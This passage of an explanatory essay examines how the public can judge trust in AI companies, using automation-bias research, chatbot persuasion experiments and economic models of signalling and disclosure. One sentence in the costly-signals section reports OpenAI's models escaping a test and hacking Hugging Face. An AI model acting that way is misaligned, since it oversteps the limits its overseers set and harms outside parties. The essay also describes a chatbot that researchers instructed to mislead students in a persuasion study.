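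Individuals can apply the test without a survey by asking what they would have seen if the company had been breaking its promise. For example, a user might trust a company to delete her conversations because she has never heard of it failing to. If independent auditors check every year and publish any failures, their silence is some evidence that the company deletes the data. If nobody checks, she would have heard nothing either way, so her trust is unwarranted even if the company deletes everything on time.

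### Calibration, resolution and specificity

The causal test is about what trust depends on. People also need to know whether they trust a company too much or too little, and whether they can tell better companies from worse ones. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people rely on machines such as autopilots, Lee and See (2004) defined three terms that help with these questions.

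*Calibration* is the match between how much people trust something and how capable it is. Overtrust and undertrust (which Lee and See call "distrust") are failures of calibration. *Resolution* is how precisely differences in trust reflect differences in capability. It is poor when people place almost the same trust in systems of very different capability. *Specificity* is how far people attach their trust to a particular part, function or time instead of to the whole.

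An invented example shows how a public can have good calibration without good resolution, or the reverse. Four companies have each promised to publish their safety tests before releasing a model. The table gives the true probability that each will keep its promise and the probabilities that two imaginary publics assign.

| Company | True probability | Public A | Public B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
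| Second | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Fourth | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Average size of error | – | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Public A has no resolution because it trusts every company equally. It trusts the first company too little and the fourth far too much, but the errors cancel out and its average is exactly right. A pollster who looked only at averages would conclude that it trusts these companies as much as they deserve. Public B trusts every company slightly too little, but it ranks them correctly and its typical error is half as large. If each public had to choose one company, B would choose the first and have a 0.9 chance of seeing the tests, while A could only pick at random and would have a 0.6 chance on average.

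A correct average is still useful for decisions that treat all the companies alike. Suppose legislators must either accept such promises from the whole industry or pass a law instead, and accepting the promises is worthwhile only if companies keep more than 55 per cent. Legislators who shared Public A's view would rightly accept the promises, while those who shared Public B's would wrongly pass the law.

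The table cannot show whether either public's trust is warranted. Public A may have based its 0.6 on the industry's overall record. In that case its trust would fall if the whole industry got worse, but not if only one company did. Public B may have studied how each company behaved, or it may have ranked them by the quality of their advertisements and happened to get the order right.

The example also leaves out specificity, since it involves one promise at one time. Lee and See distinguish *functional* specificity, which is trusting different functions to different degrees, from *temporal* specificity, which is adjusting trust as capability changes from moment to moment. Jacovi and colleagues quote Robert Hoffman, a researcher on human–machine trust, who was sure that his word processor would handle simple documents and just as sure that it would crash on documents that were long or had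 several high-resolution images. After every upgrade he became wary of many functions again. Someone could likewise trust an AI company to handle data but not to report its risks, and reconsider both when the company changes hands.

### The threshold for relying on someone

People deciding whether to rely on a company need to know what they stand to gain and lose, as well as how trustworthy it is. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, a lecture from 1981–82, the sociologist James Coleman compared placing trust to placing a bet.

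One of his examples is a Norwegian shipowner who telephoned the merchant bank Hambros on a Friday afternoon because an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship until it received £200,000. The bank's manager arranged the payment within minutes, without a contract. Hambros could expect interest and future business if the shipowner repaid the money, but would lose £200,000 if he didn't.

Let *p* be the probability that the other party does what you are relying on it to do. You gain *G* if it does and lose *L* if it doesn't, both measured against not relying on it at all. The expected gain from relying is *pG* and the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*, so relying is worthwhile on average when

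*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*.

Adding *pL* to both sides gives *p*(*G* + *L*) > *L*, and dividing by *G* + *L* gives

*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

Coleman wrote the same rule as *p*/(1 − *p*) > *L*/*G*. The threshold for *p* is 0.9 if the possible loss is nine times the gain, and 0.999 if it is 999 times the gain.

This is one reason the same company can merit trust for one purpose and not for another. Suppose a company keeps any given commitment with probability 0.95. A small firm is considering using the company's software to handle its customer list, and a leak would cost nine times what the firm would save. The firm should go ahead, since 0.95 is above 0.9. A government is deciding whether to accept the company's assurance that a new model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, and the harm from wrongly accepting it would be 999 times the benefit of rightly accepting it. The government should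 refuse, since 0.95 is below 0.999, even though it considers the company just as reliable as the firm does. In reality, the probability would probably differ between the two tasks as well.

A very high threshold is also hard to verify. A company with a 0.99 chance of keeping each promise has about a 37 per cent chance of keeping a hundred in a row, if the outcomes are independent. A perfect record of a hundred promises therefore can't show that a company has reached 0.999.

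The rule also gives a way to measure the effect of the two imaginary publics' errors. If gain and loss are equal, the threshold is 0.5. Public A relies on all four companies and gains 0.8*G* in total on average, because its loss on the fourth company offsets part of its gains on the others. Public B relies only on the first two and gains 1.2*G*. If the loss is twice the gain, the threshold rises to about 0.67. Public A now relies on nobody and gains nothing. Public B relies on the first company and gains 0.7*G*, but misses another 0.1*G* from the second because of its undertrust.

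Coleman thought that *p* was often the least well known of the three quantities. He said people look for information to move their estimate of it well above or below the threshold, so that they can be confident in their decision. Learning more about a company is therefore most valuable when the estimate is close to the threshold, since further reassurance about a company already far above it would not change the decision.

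James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, points out that two people with equally strong reputations may merit different decisions under Coleman's rule, because the ratio of loss to gain differs. He also criticises the rule for leaving out alternatives to trust, such as monitoring and insurance, and for not explaining where *p* comes from. In his model, an employer can pay to monitor a worker, which makes the worker more likely to do the job. The employer's decision depends on how tempted to shirk the worker seems, given the incentives and the worker's character. People dealing with an AI company have similar options. If the small firm withheld its most sensitive records, cutting the possible loss from nine times the gain to four times, its threshold would fall from 0.9 to 0.8.

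Coleman's rule is for people who neither seek nor avoid risk, and a cautious person would want a higher probability before trusting. The rule can also mislead when the person deciding isn't the one who would be harmed. A hospital manager who counted the hospital's losses from a faulty AI model but not the patients' would set the threshold too low.

### What people say and what they do

People's behaviour is an imperfect measure of their trust in a company, since the stakes also affect whether they rely on it. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An operator may trust a machine's automatic controls but not have time to switch them on. Schlicker and colleagues note that time pressure or conformity can also lead people to use a system they don't particularly trust.

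Researchers disagree about whether to measure trust by what people report or by how they behave. Of the 65 papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, about 40 per cent used self-reports, 26 per cent measured behaviour and 20 per cent did both. The rest included no study with users.

Questionnaires can capture attitudes that do not show in behaviour, but it is hard to say what score a system deserves. If a system is right 80 per cent of the time, nothing determines whether a user should rate it five or six out of seven. Schlicker and colleagues criticise a widely used questionnaire for mixing statements about the system's integrity, whether the user can trust it and whether the user is familiar with it. A person can trust an unfamiliar system, so familiarity measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

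Behaviour is easier to compare with a correct answer. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could delegate some of the images to an automated aid. Participants earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could work out the ideal number of images to delegate. Delegating 18 might count as overtrust and delegating only 10 as undertrust. But participants may have delegated extra images just to save themselves work.

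Both kinds of study need something to be at stake. Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a model with a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness, because nobody is vulnerable if the model fails. A survey question about "AI companies" has a similar weakness if respondents have no particular risk in mind.

Wischnewski and colleagues found that researchers most often test calibration by checking whether people trust a reliable system more than an unreliable one. This can show that people rank systems correctly, but not that they trust each one the right amount. A public that rated the four companies at 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 would rank them correctly but trust the fourth far too much, and its average error of about 0.38 would be nearly twice Public A's.

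Opinion polls usually lack even this comparison. Coleman began his lecture with a graph of how many Americans had "a great deal of confidence" in the people running nine kinds of institution, including major companies, Congress and the military. Confidence fell in seven of them between 1966 and 1976. Americans may have become too cynical, or they may have been too trusting before. We can't tell which from the graph, because it doesn't measure how trustworthy the institutions were.

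A survey about AI companies could do better by asking how likely each company is to keep a particular promise by a particular date. Researchers could later check what happened and calculate calibration and resolution. They would need many promises, because a company that keeps one might have had a 0.9 or a 0.3 chance of keeping it. Outsiders would also need to be able to find out whether each promise was kept, so the method would work well for a deadline to publish test results and much less well for a promise to hold back dangerous capabilities.

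## How people come to trust machines too much or too little

Unlike pollsters, researchers who study trust in machines can set a machine's reliability themselves and see whether people notice. Over several decades they have done this with decision aids, robots and, more recently, chatbots. Many of the errors people made in these studies could also affect trust in a company, but companies differ from machines, so not all the results carry over.

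### Misuse and disuse

In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley named two opposite failures. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Misuse and disuse describe what people do, whereas overtrust and undertrust describe their attitudes.

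False alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs on one voyage in a thousand, and an alarm detects 99 per cent of faults but also sounds on 1 per cent of the other voyages. In 100,000 voyages there will be 99 genuine alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of alarms are genuine. A crew might well start to ignore them, and would then miss nearly every fault the alarm could have caught.

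The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty is a well-known case of misuse. On 10 June 1995 the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people aboard. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) explains how the ship came to be 17 miles from where its officers thought it was.

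Less than an hour after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver began estimating the ship's position from speed and heading alone, without accounting for wind or current. It displayed codes indicating this, but no officer noticed them for more than 34 hours. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but used figures from the same receiver. A separate radio navigation system was working, and regularly comparing its position with the receiver's would have revealed the error.

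The officers also relied on an alarm that compared the GPS position with the autopilot's estimate and sounded if they differed by more than 200 metres. Once the cable had come loose, both positions came from the same speed and heading data, so they matched and the alarm stayed silent. The officers' trust was unwarranted to the extent that it depended on this silence, because the alarm would have stayed silent wherever the ship was.

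The NTSB blamed overtrust, but also poor training, the design of the bridge equipment and the second officer, who took no action when lookouts reported unexpected lights and discoloured water. He told the ship's master he had seen a buoy when he hadn't. An accident with so many causes can illustrate misuse, but researchers need experiments to measure how strongly trust affects behaviour.

### Following a machine that has just failed

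*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what a machine indicates without checking it independently. It can lead people to do nothing because no alarm has sounded, as on the Royal Majesty, or to do the wrong thing because a machine recommends it. An earlier review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributed the bias to limited attention. People are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about.

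Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency even if it had navigated badly before. The robot first led each of 26 participants to a room, and half of them saw it navigate badly on the way. The researchers then staged a fire with artificial smoke and an alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot's directions, including those who had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

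According to Georgia Tech's account of the research, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a hidden researcher controlled the robot. In the bad version, it entered the wrong room and went in circles. During the fire, it pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway participants had entered through. In a smaller follow-up, the robot directed six people to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Gizmodo reported that two went in, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left through the emergency exit.

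Going to the back exit wasn't obviously foolish, since a building's guide robot might know where the fire was. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust, but only six people faced it. The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure, but they didn't test that explanation. Some participants may also have suspected that the fire was staged and done what the experiment seemed to require.

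In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked online participants to escape from two virtual mazes and let them choose each time whether to use a guide robot. A good robot reached the exit within 30 seconds. One bad robot took 90 seconds, and another stopped in a corner that had no exit. Self-reported trust fell by 53 per cent when the robot performed badly, and people who reported less trust were much less likely to use it again.

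So a bad performance made people less willing to rely on a robot on a screen, but not on a robot in a smoky corridor. The settings differed in several ways, including whether the robot was physically present and how realistic the danger seemed, and neither experiment shows which differences mattered.

The maze researchers also had to drop several kinds of failure after a pilot study because participants didn't recognise them as failures. One robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. The final experiments therefore measured how people react to failures they can see.

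### Abandoning a machine after seeing it err

Visible errors can also make people trust a machine too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes five studies in which people could use a statistical model that predicted better than they did. In the first, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. Some first saw 15 practice cases, with feedback on the model's predictions, their own or both. A control group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

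Choosing the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for relying on their own predictions. Yet participants who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. They also had less confidence in it, rating it about 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.1 in the other group. Seeing their own mistakes, which were larger on average than the model's, did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves.

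Across the five studies, 83 per cent of the people who saw both the model's and a human's predictions saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that compared groups, even these people were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. Vanity can't fully explain this, because the effect also appeared when participants chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's.

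One of the studies shows that a justified fall in trust can still lead people to make worse decisions. It asked 1,036 people to consider a model that ranked the 50 American states by number of airline passengers. The control group expected the model to rank about 30 states exactly right, but it got only 6 right. Those who had seen it perform expected about 15. They were also less likely to choose the model, although it made only about half as much error as they did. Choosing well required comparing the model with the human alternative, and most people who felt equally confident in both chose the human.

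*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This is compatible with *Algorithm aversion*, which doesn't show that people dislike machine advice in general. Dietvorst's control group also had more confidence in the model than in themselves, and people's choices changed because they saw the model's errors. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore expected less aversion where errors go unseen, as with software that doctors use but patients never see.

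People also differ in how strongly they react to changes in a machine's reliability. In *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), 225 participants searched 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons, with help from an automated aid whose reliability varied. Those who expected automation to be trustworthy were more responsive to evidence than the sceptics, adjusting their trust more when the aid's reliability rose or fell.

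The difference disappeared when the researchers changed what participants believed caused the aid's errors. The study suggests that blaming errors on something outside the machine helps people learn when the machine is less reliable. Blaming crowded suitcases seems sensible if a scanner struggles with them, but it could also excuse a bad scanner. A larger reaction can also be excessive.

### Advice from language models

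Most of these machines gave a direction or a number. A chatbot can also argue for its answer and reply to objections, which might make its errors easier or harder to notice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments.

In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. After each conversation, students learned the correct answer. The fifth conversation was about a question they felt unsure of, and the chatbot always disagreed with them. A second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody learned the correct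 answers. The table gives the percentage who adopted the chatbot's answer to the fifth question.

| | Chatbot always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students learned the answers | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| Students did not learn the answers | 90 | 88 | 89 |

When students received feedback, they relied more on the better chatbot, though most still followed the one that had been wrong all four times. Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no detectable difference to how much they relied on it.

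The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and some of them saw only an answer from the chatbot instead of having a conversation with it. This time the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had conversations and feedback, those who had learned to trust the chatbot were easier to mislead. In this group, 67 per cent gave up their correct answer if the chatbot had previously been right, compared with 21 per cent if it had been wrong. Without feedback the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

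These conditions were harsh because the researchers instructed the chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to invent facts, which a normal assistant isn't meant to do. Whether the chatbot was right also made some difference. In the students' first conversations, about questions they felt sure of, it persuaded 84 per cent of those it disagreed with when it was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong. Knowing something about a subject seems to offer some protection, but people often ask chatbots about things they don't know.

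*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports another experiment, in which participants received AI advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. They overrode right advice in 20.8 per cent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent, or 30.5 per cent in total. They therefore rejected about 28 per cent of the good advice (20.8/75) and 39 per cent of the bad advice (9.7/25). They rejected bad advice more often than good, but not by enough to benefit. Even if every rejection of bad advice had led to a right answer, they would have been right about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if they had always followed the advice. The same people misused the advice in some trials and disused it in others, so making them more or less trusting overall would have reduced one error and increased the other.

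Experts with plenty of feedback did much better. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams alongside 16 AI agents. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best models. The researchers recorded two kinds of decision over 24 matches.

The first decision, made 387 times, was whether to let an agent answer on its own. In one match, an agent heard the start of a question about a large-headed man in a colourful top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent for the rest of the game. Muting agents gained points for eight of the nine teams, but the teams rarely chose the best moment. With hindsight, 73 per cent of these decisions came too late and 18 per cent too early. The early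 ones were further from the best moment, by almost ten questions on average. The teams were usually slow to give up on a bad agent, but they occasionally gave up on a useful one far too soon.

In the second kind of decision, made 1,440 times, the players made their own guess and then chose whether to adopt an agent's suggestion. Their first guesses were right 42.8 per cent of the time and their final answers 81.7 per cent. They failed to adopt correct suggestions in 3.9 per cent of opportunities, and abandoned a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7 per cent. But when one agent supported the players' wrong guess, they failed to adopt the other agent's correct answer 64.5 per cent of the time.

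As the matches went on, the teams became much better at picking the right agent when the agents disagreed. They had immediate feedback, knew the subject and could compare several agents, which probably explains much of the contrast with the students who never learned the answers. But Gor and colleagues observed a tournament and didn't assign teams to different conditions, so they can't separate the effects of expertise, feedback and practice.

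### First impressions, fluency and the maker

Several explanations of misplaced trust are plausible, but the experimental support for them varies a great deal.

There is good evidence that people's initial level of trust can persist. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students tended to trust the chatbot from the first conversation, and they relied on it less only when feedback revealed its mistakes. This doesn't show that early errors matter more than later ones. To test that, researchers would have to give different people the same errors in different orders. The quiz teams that muted agents far too soon may have overreacted to early mistakes, but this is an inference from how they played.

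The evidence about fluent and humanlike behaviour is more mixed. In the third chatbot experiment, 42 per cent of students adopted a wrong answer after a conversation, compared with 17 per cent after seeing the answer alone. The researchers assigned students at random, so the conversation must have caused the difference. But a conversation contains reasons as well as fluent prose, so it is unclear how much fluency contributed. In a fourth experiment, participants followed a chatbot 83 per cent of the time and a human adviser 65 per cent. Both could hold a conversation, so humanlike behaviour alone can't explain why participants followed the chatbot more often.

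Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success in these conversations, though the researchers did not vary it experimentally. Lee and See describe older research in which dominant people preferred software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this", while submissive people preferred "Perhaps you should do this". A machine's tone can evidently affect how willing people are to accept it, even though either phrase could come with good or bad advice.

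Trust could also pass between a product and its maker. A person who finds a chatbot accurate may conclude that the company is honest, and someone who admires the company may check the chatbot less. Both seem likely, but they remain guesses because the experiments described here measured trust in a robot, a model or an adviser, not in the company behind it. The baggage-screening study offers only indirect support. It suggests that trust in a machine depends partly on what people blame for its errors, so it may matter whether they blame a chatbot's mistake on the chatbot, the developer or the question. A direct test would need to change one kind of trust and measure both.

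### From machines to companies

An operator usually repeats one task and soon learns whether the machine was right. The public gets much less feedback on whether an AI company reports risks honestly or holds back dangerous capabilities, since failures may be rare or hidden.

Some invented figures show how much difference this makes. Suppose an operator doesn't know whether a machine errs 5 per cent or 25 per cent of the time. Twenty correct results in a row have a probability of about 0.36 with the better machine (0.95²⁰) and 0.003 with the worse one (0.75²⁰), a ratio of over 100. Now suppose a careful company has a 0.2 per cent chance of a serious failure each year and a careless one has a 2 per cent chance. Five years without a failure have a probability of 0.99 for the careful company and 0.90 for the careless one. The ratio is only 1.1, although the careless company is ten times as likely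 to have a serious failure in any given year. If half of all failures stay hidden, the ratio is even closer to 1.

The finding that trust stops following reliability when people get no feedback therefore probably applies to companies, even more strongly. The third chatbot experiment established it through random assignment, and the arithmetic gives a separate reason to expect it. The public does get some feedback, because journalists, courts and inspectors sometimes uncover failures, but that feedback is limited to what they can find and choose to report.

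Companies can also adapt to what outsiders check, which the machines in these experiments did not do. The closest parallel is the chatbot that was right four times under observation and then talked 67 per cent of students out of a correct answer. A company with an excellent product might similarly find it easier to mislead people about a danger they can't check. This parallel is only suggestive, because the chatbot's good and bad advice concerned the same kind of question, while product quality and honesty about risk are different matters.

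Students also had trouble telling incompetence from deception. Those whose chatbot had always been wrong rated accidental error and deliberate misleading as almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, even though they had seen the correct answers. Outsiders who learn that a company published a false test result will probably have the same trouble telling whether the company made a mistake or lied. Someone with access to internal documents would have a better chance of finding out.

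Algorithm aversion is harder to apply to trust in companies. Dietvorst's participants forgave human errors more readily than a model's, and a company consists of both people and machines, so it isn't clear whether the public would judge its errors as human or machine errors. Still, if people react to the errors they see without comparing the alternatives, a company that reports its failures may lose trust to a rival that hides them. Participants in these studies often abandoned the better forecaster even after seeing both records, and the public usually has less information to compare.

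The evacuation experiment is the least relevant to companies, because participants had to decide quickly in apparent danger, with a robot in front of them, while people can take months to form a view of a company. The high initial trust in chatbots may not extend to companies either, since people may expect quite different things of an industry than of a helpful-looking assistant. Those expectations could still affect how they respond to evidence. If the baggage-screening result holds for companies, people who expect a developer to be untrustworthy will react less both when it improves and when it gets worse, so being harder to fool at first wouldn't necessarily make them better judges.

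Finally, misuse and disuse are possible only when people can choose whether to rely on a machine. The quiz teams could mute an agent, and the people in the maze could refuse the robot, but many people affected by AI companies can't opt out. Findings about when people stop relying on a machine therefore can't predict what these people will do if they distrust the developer. They may complain, vote for stricter rules or do nothing, and none of these experiments measured those responses.

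## Weighing what a company says about itself

Because the public gets so little direct feedback, it depends heavily on an AI company's own blog posts, interviews, safety policies and system cards. A statement in any of these supports trust only to the extent that an untrustworthy company would be less likely to make it.

### Likelihood ratios

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the company is trustworthy than if it is not. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should leave people's opinion of the company unchanged. A higher ratio supports trust, and a lower one supports distrust.

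Suppose there are 200 AI companies, 100 trustworthy and 100 not (all figures here are invented). An outsider who knows nothing else about a company should put the probability that it is trustworthy at 0.50. Now suppose 95 of the trustworthy companies publish a safety report, and so do 80 of the untrustworthy ones, because customers expect it. Of the 175 companies that publish, 95 are trustworthy, so a published report raises the probability only to 0.54. Of the 25 that don't publish, 5 are trustworthy, so a missing report lowers it to 0.20. A published report is weak evidence of trustworthiness because most untrustworthy companies publish one too, while a missing report is much stronger evidence against a company because very few trustworthy companies don't publish one.

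Odds make it easier to combine several pieces of evidence. The odds are the probability that a company is trustworthy divided by the probability that it isn't, and each piece of evidence multiplies them by its likelihood ratio. Here the odds start at 1. Publication has a ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, which raises the odds to 1.19 and the probability to 1.19/2.19, or 0.54. Suppose an independent laboratory then runs a test that 90 per cent of trustworthy companies pass and 30 per cent of untrustworthy ones pass. A pass has a ratio of 3, so it raises the odds to 3.56 and the probability to 0.78. A failure has a ratio of 0.10/0.70, or 0.14, and would cut the probability from 0.54 to about 0.15.

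Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent, which here means that among equally trustworthy companies, those that publish reports are no more likely to pass the test than those that don't. People often break this rule by counting the same information twice. Suppose that, instead of the laboratory's test, two consultancies each publish a favourable assessment of the company, but both rely on the same spreadsheet of results, supplied by the company. The spreadsheet looks good at 90 per cent of trustworthy companies and 30 per cent of untrustworthy ones, and whenever it looks good, both consultancies say so. Two favourable assessments are then as probable as one, so the ratio is still 3. A reader who treated them as independent would multiply the odds by 9 and raise the probability from 0.54 to 0.91 instead of 0.78.

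Another assessment of a company's claims adds evidence if its writers ran their own tests or might have caught an error the others missed. But ten news stories based on one press release provide little more evidence than the press release alone.

Nobody knows the percentages for real companies, but rough guesses can be enough. If anywhere from 60 to 95 per cent of untrustworthy companies published reports, publication would raise the probability that a company is trustworthy to 0.61 at most, so an outsider can be fairly sure that publication deserves little weight.

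### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it, and the listener can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, examines how much information such talk can convey. In their model, an expert who knows something the listener doesn't sends her a message, and she then makes a decision that affects them both. She knows how the expert's interests differ from her own. Crawford and Sobel found that the expert can convey some information if the two people's interests are close enough, but that the message becomes vaguer as those interests diverge and eventually conveys nothing.

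An invented example based on their model shows why. Suppose a new model's danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows it. A regulator wants restrictions that match the danger exactly, while the company wants them to be 0.1 lower. If the regulator believed whatever number the company gave, the company would always understate the danger by 0.1, so the regulator can't trust exact numbers.

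But the company can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 0.7. If it says "below", the regulator assumes the middle of that range and sets restrictions at 0.35. If it says "above", the regulator sets them at 0.85. A company whose model has a danger of 0.8 wants restrictions of 0.7, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it admits the danger even though nobody could punish it for lying. The dividing line is 0.7 because a company there would want restrictions of 0.6, halfway between the two levels, and so would have no preference between the two answers. No finer division would work in this example, and if the company wanted restrictions at least 0.25 below the danger level, the regulator could learn nothing from what it said.

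A company has reason to tell the truth about its risks when restrictions that are far too light would hurt it as well, perhaps because an accident would ruin it. So a statement that is easy to make whether or not it is true is most believable where the company and its listeners want the same thing. Any company would like the public to believe "Safety is our highest priority," whether or not it is true. A warning that a chatbot often miscalculates drug doses is just as easy to write, but it is more believable because neither the company nor its hospital customers want a fatal error.

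The model covers a single conversation. A company that makes statements every month also has a reputation to protect, at least on matters where outsiders eventually learn the truth.

### Costly signals

A company can make itself more believable by doing something that an untrustworthy company would not find worthwhile. The economist Michael Spence explained this in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education as his example. Employers can't tell how productive an applicant will be, but they can see how much education the applicant has. Suppose less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2. A unit of education costs less productive workers 1, because they find it harder, and more productive workers 0.5.

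If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, a less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, and so doesn't get the education. A more productive worker spends only 0.75 for the same gain, and so does get it. The employers judge both correctly, even if the workers learn nothing useful.

The signal works because it costs a careless company more than a careful one, not because it is expensive. An expensive safety conference shows that a company is rich, but a careless company could hold the same conference for the same price. Suppose instead (the figures are again invented) that a company offers to pay its customers $100 million if an independent inspector finds that it has broken its promise to delete their data. The expected cost is $2 million for a careful company with a 2 per cent chance of breaking the promise, and $40 million for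 a careless company with a 40 per cent chance. If looking trustworthy brings in $10 million of extra business, only the careful company will make the offer.

The same offer would stop working if looking trustworthy became worth $50 million, because even the careless company would then profit from making it. A signal that was convincing when AI companies were small may therefore mean less now that they have much more to gain.

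Letting outsiders test a model and publish whatever they find is probably a costly signal, since a company with more to hide risks more by allowing it. Asking for stricter regulation is harder to classify. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state to toughen an AI safety law it had opposed, after its models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI risked little by asking, since legislators might refuse and the request could improve its image after an embarrassing incident. If legislators agreed, OpenAI would have to follow stricter rules, but so would its rivals. An untrustworthy company would have somewhat more to fear from those rules, so the request is plausibly weak evidence in OpenAI's favour. It would be stronger evidence if the company adopted the rules immediately and agreed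 to pay a penalty for breaking them.

### What silence reveals

Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, 1981) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*, 1981) argued that buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news if the seller could have proved any good news it had.

Suppose five companies have scored 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on a safety test, and customers can verify any score that a company publishes. At first, customers assume that a silent company has the average score of 60, so the companies with 80 and 100 publish to show that they did better. Customers then realise that the companies still silent average only 40, so the company with 60 publishes too. That leaves an average of 30, so the company with 40 publishes. Only the company with 20 stays silent, and customers can infer that it has the lowest score.

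If this argument held for AI companies, almost all of them would disclose almost everything. But the argument depends on several conditions that often fail. Publishing has to be nearly free. If it cost each company the equivalent of 12 points, the company with 40 would stay silent, because publishing would gain it only 10 points over the average of 30, and customers couldn't tell it from the company with 20. Customers also have to notice when a company publishes nothing and be able to verify what companies do publish, or the company with 20 could claim 100.

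To treat a company's silence as a sign of bad results, outsiders must also know that it has results to report. A company may be silent because it never ran the test, and if outsiders accept that excuse, a careless company has a reason to avoid tests that might go badly. This seems to be a serious problem in AI, because outsiders often don't know which tests a company has run.

Finally, the companies and their audience have to agree about what counts as good news. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) pointed out in comments on a draft report on AI policy in California that companies may see disclosing hazardous capabilities as a risk to their reputations. An investor might welcome a capability that a regulator would fear, so a silent company could be hiding weakness from investors or danger from regulators. It may also have a legitimate reason for silence, such as preventing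 the spread of instructions for a weapon.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests that many AI companies still disclose little. Its researchers score companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about training data, computing power, risks, the effects of their products and other matters. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies and found an average of 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, those two companies shared nothing about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them.

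Part of the fall may be due to a harder test, since the researchers changed the indicators in 2025 and raised the standard for several. But companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 per cent of the companies its researchers contacted agreed to submit a transparency report, down from 74 per cent in 2024. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before.

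Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid very low scores but have no incentive to earn very high ones. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did much better, taking the top three places. This may be because business customers ask more questions and notice when they get no answer, as Grossman and Milgrom's argument requires. The index doesn't test that explanation.

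A low score does not show that a company is unsafe. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on how much effort companies put into reporting, and many of the indicators have little to do with danger. O'Neill made a related objection to school league tables, which count exam passes as if marks in every subject were equivalent. A company could likewise gain a point for disclosing its energy use and lose one for hiding a risk, without changing its total. The relevant indicators are a better guide than the total to how a company handles a particular task, such as reporting dangers honestly.

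### Statements backed by law

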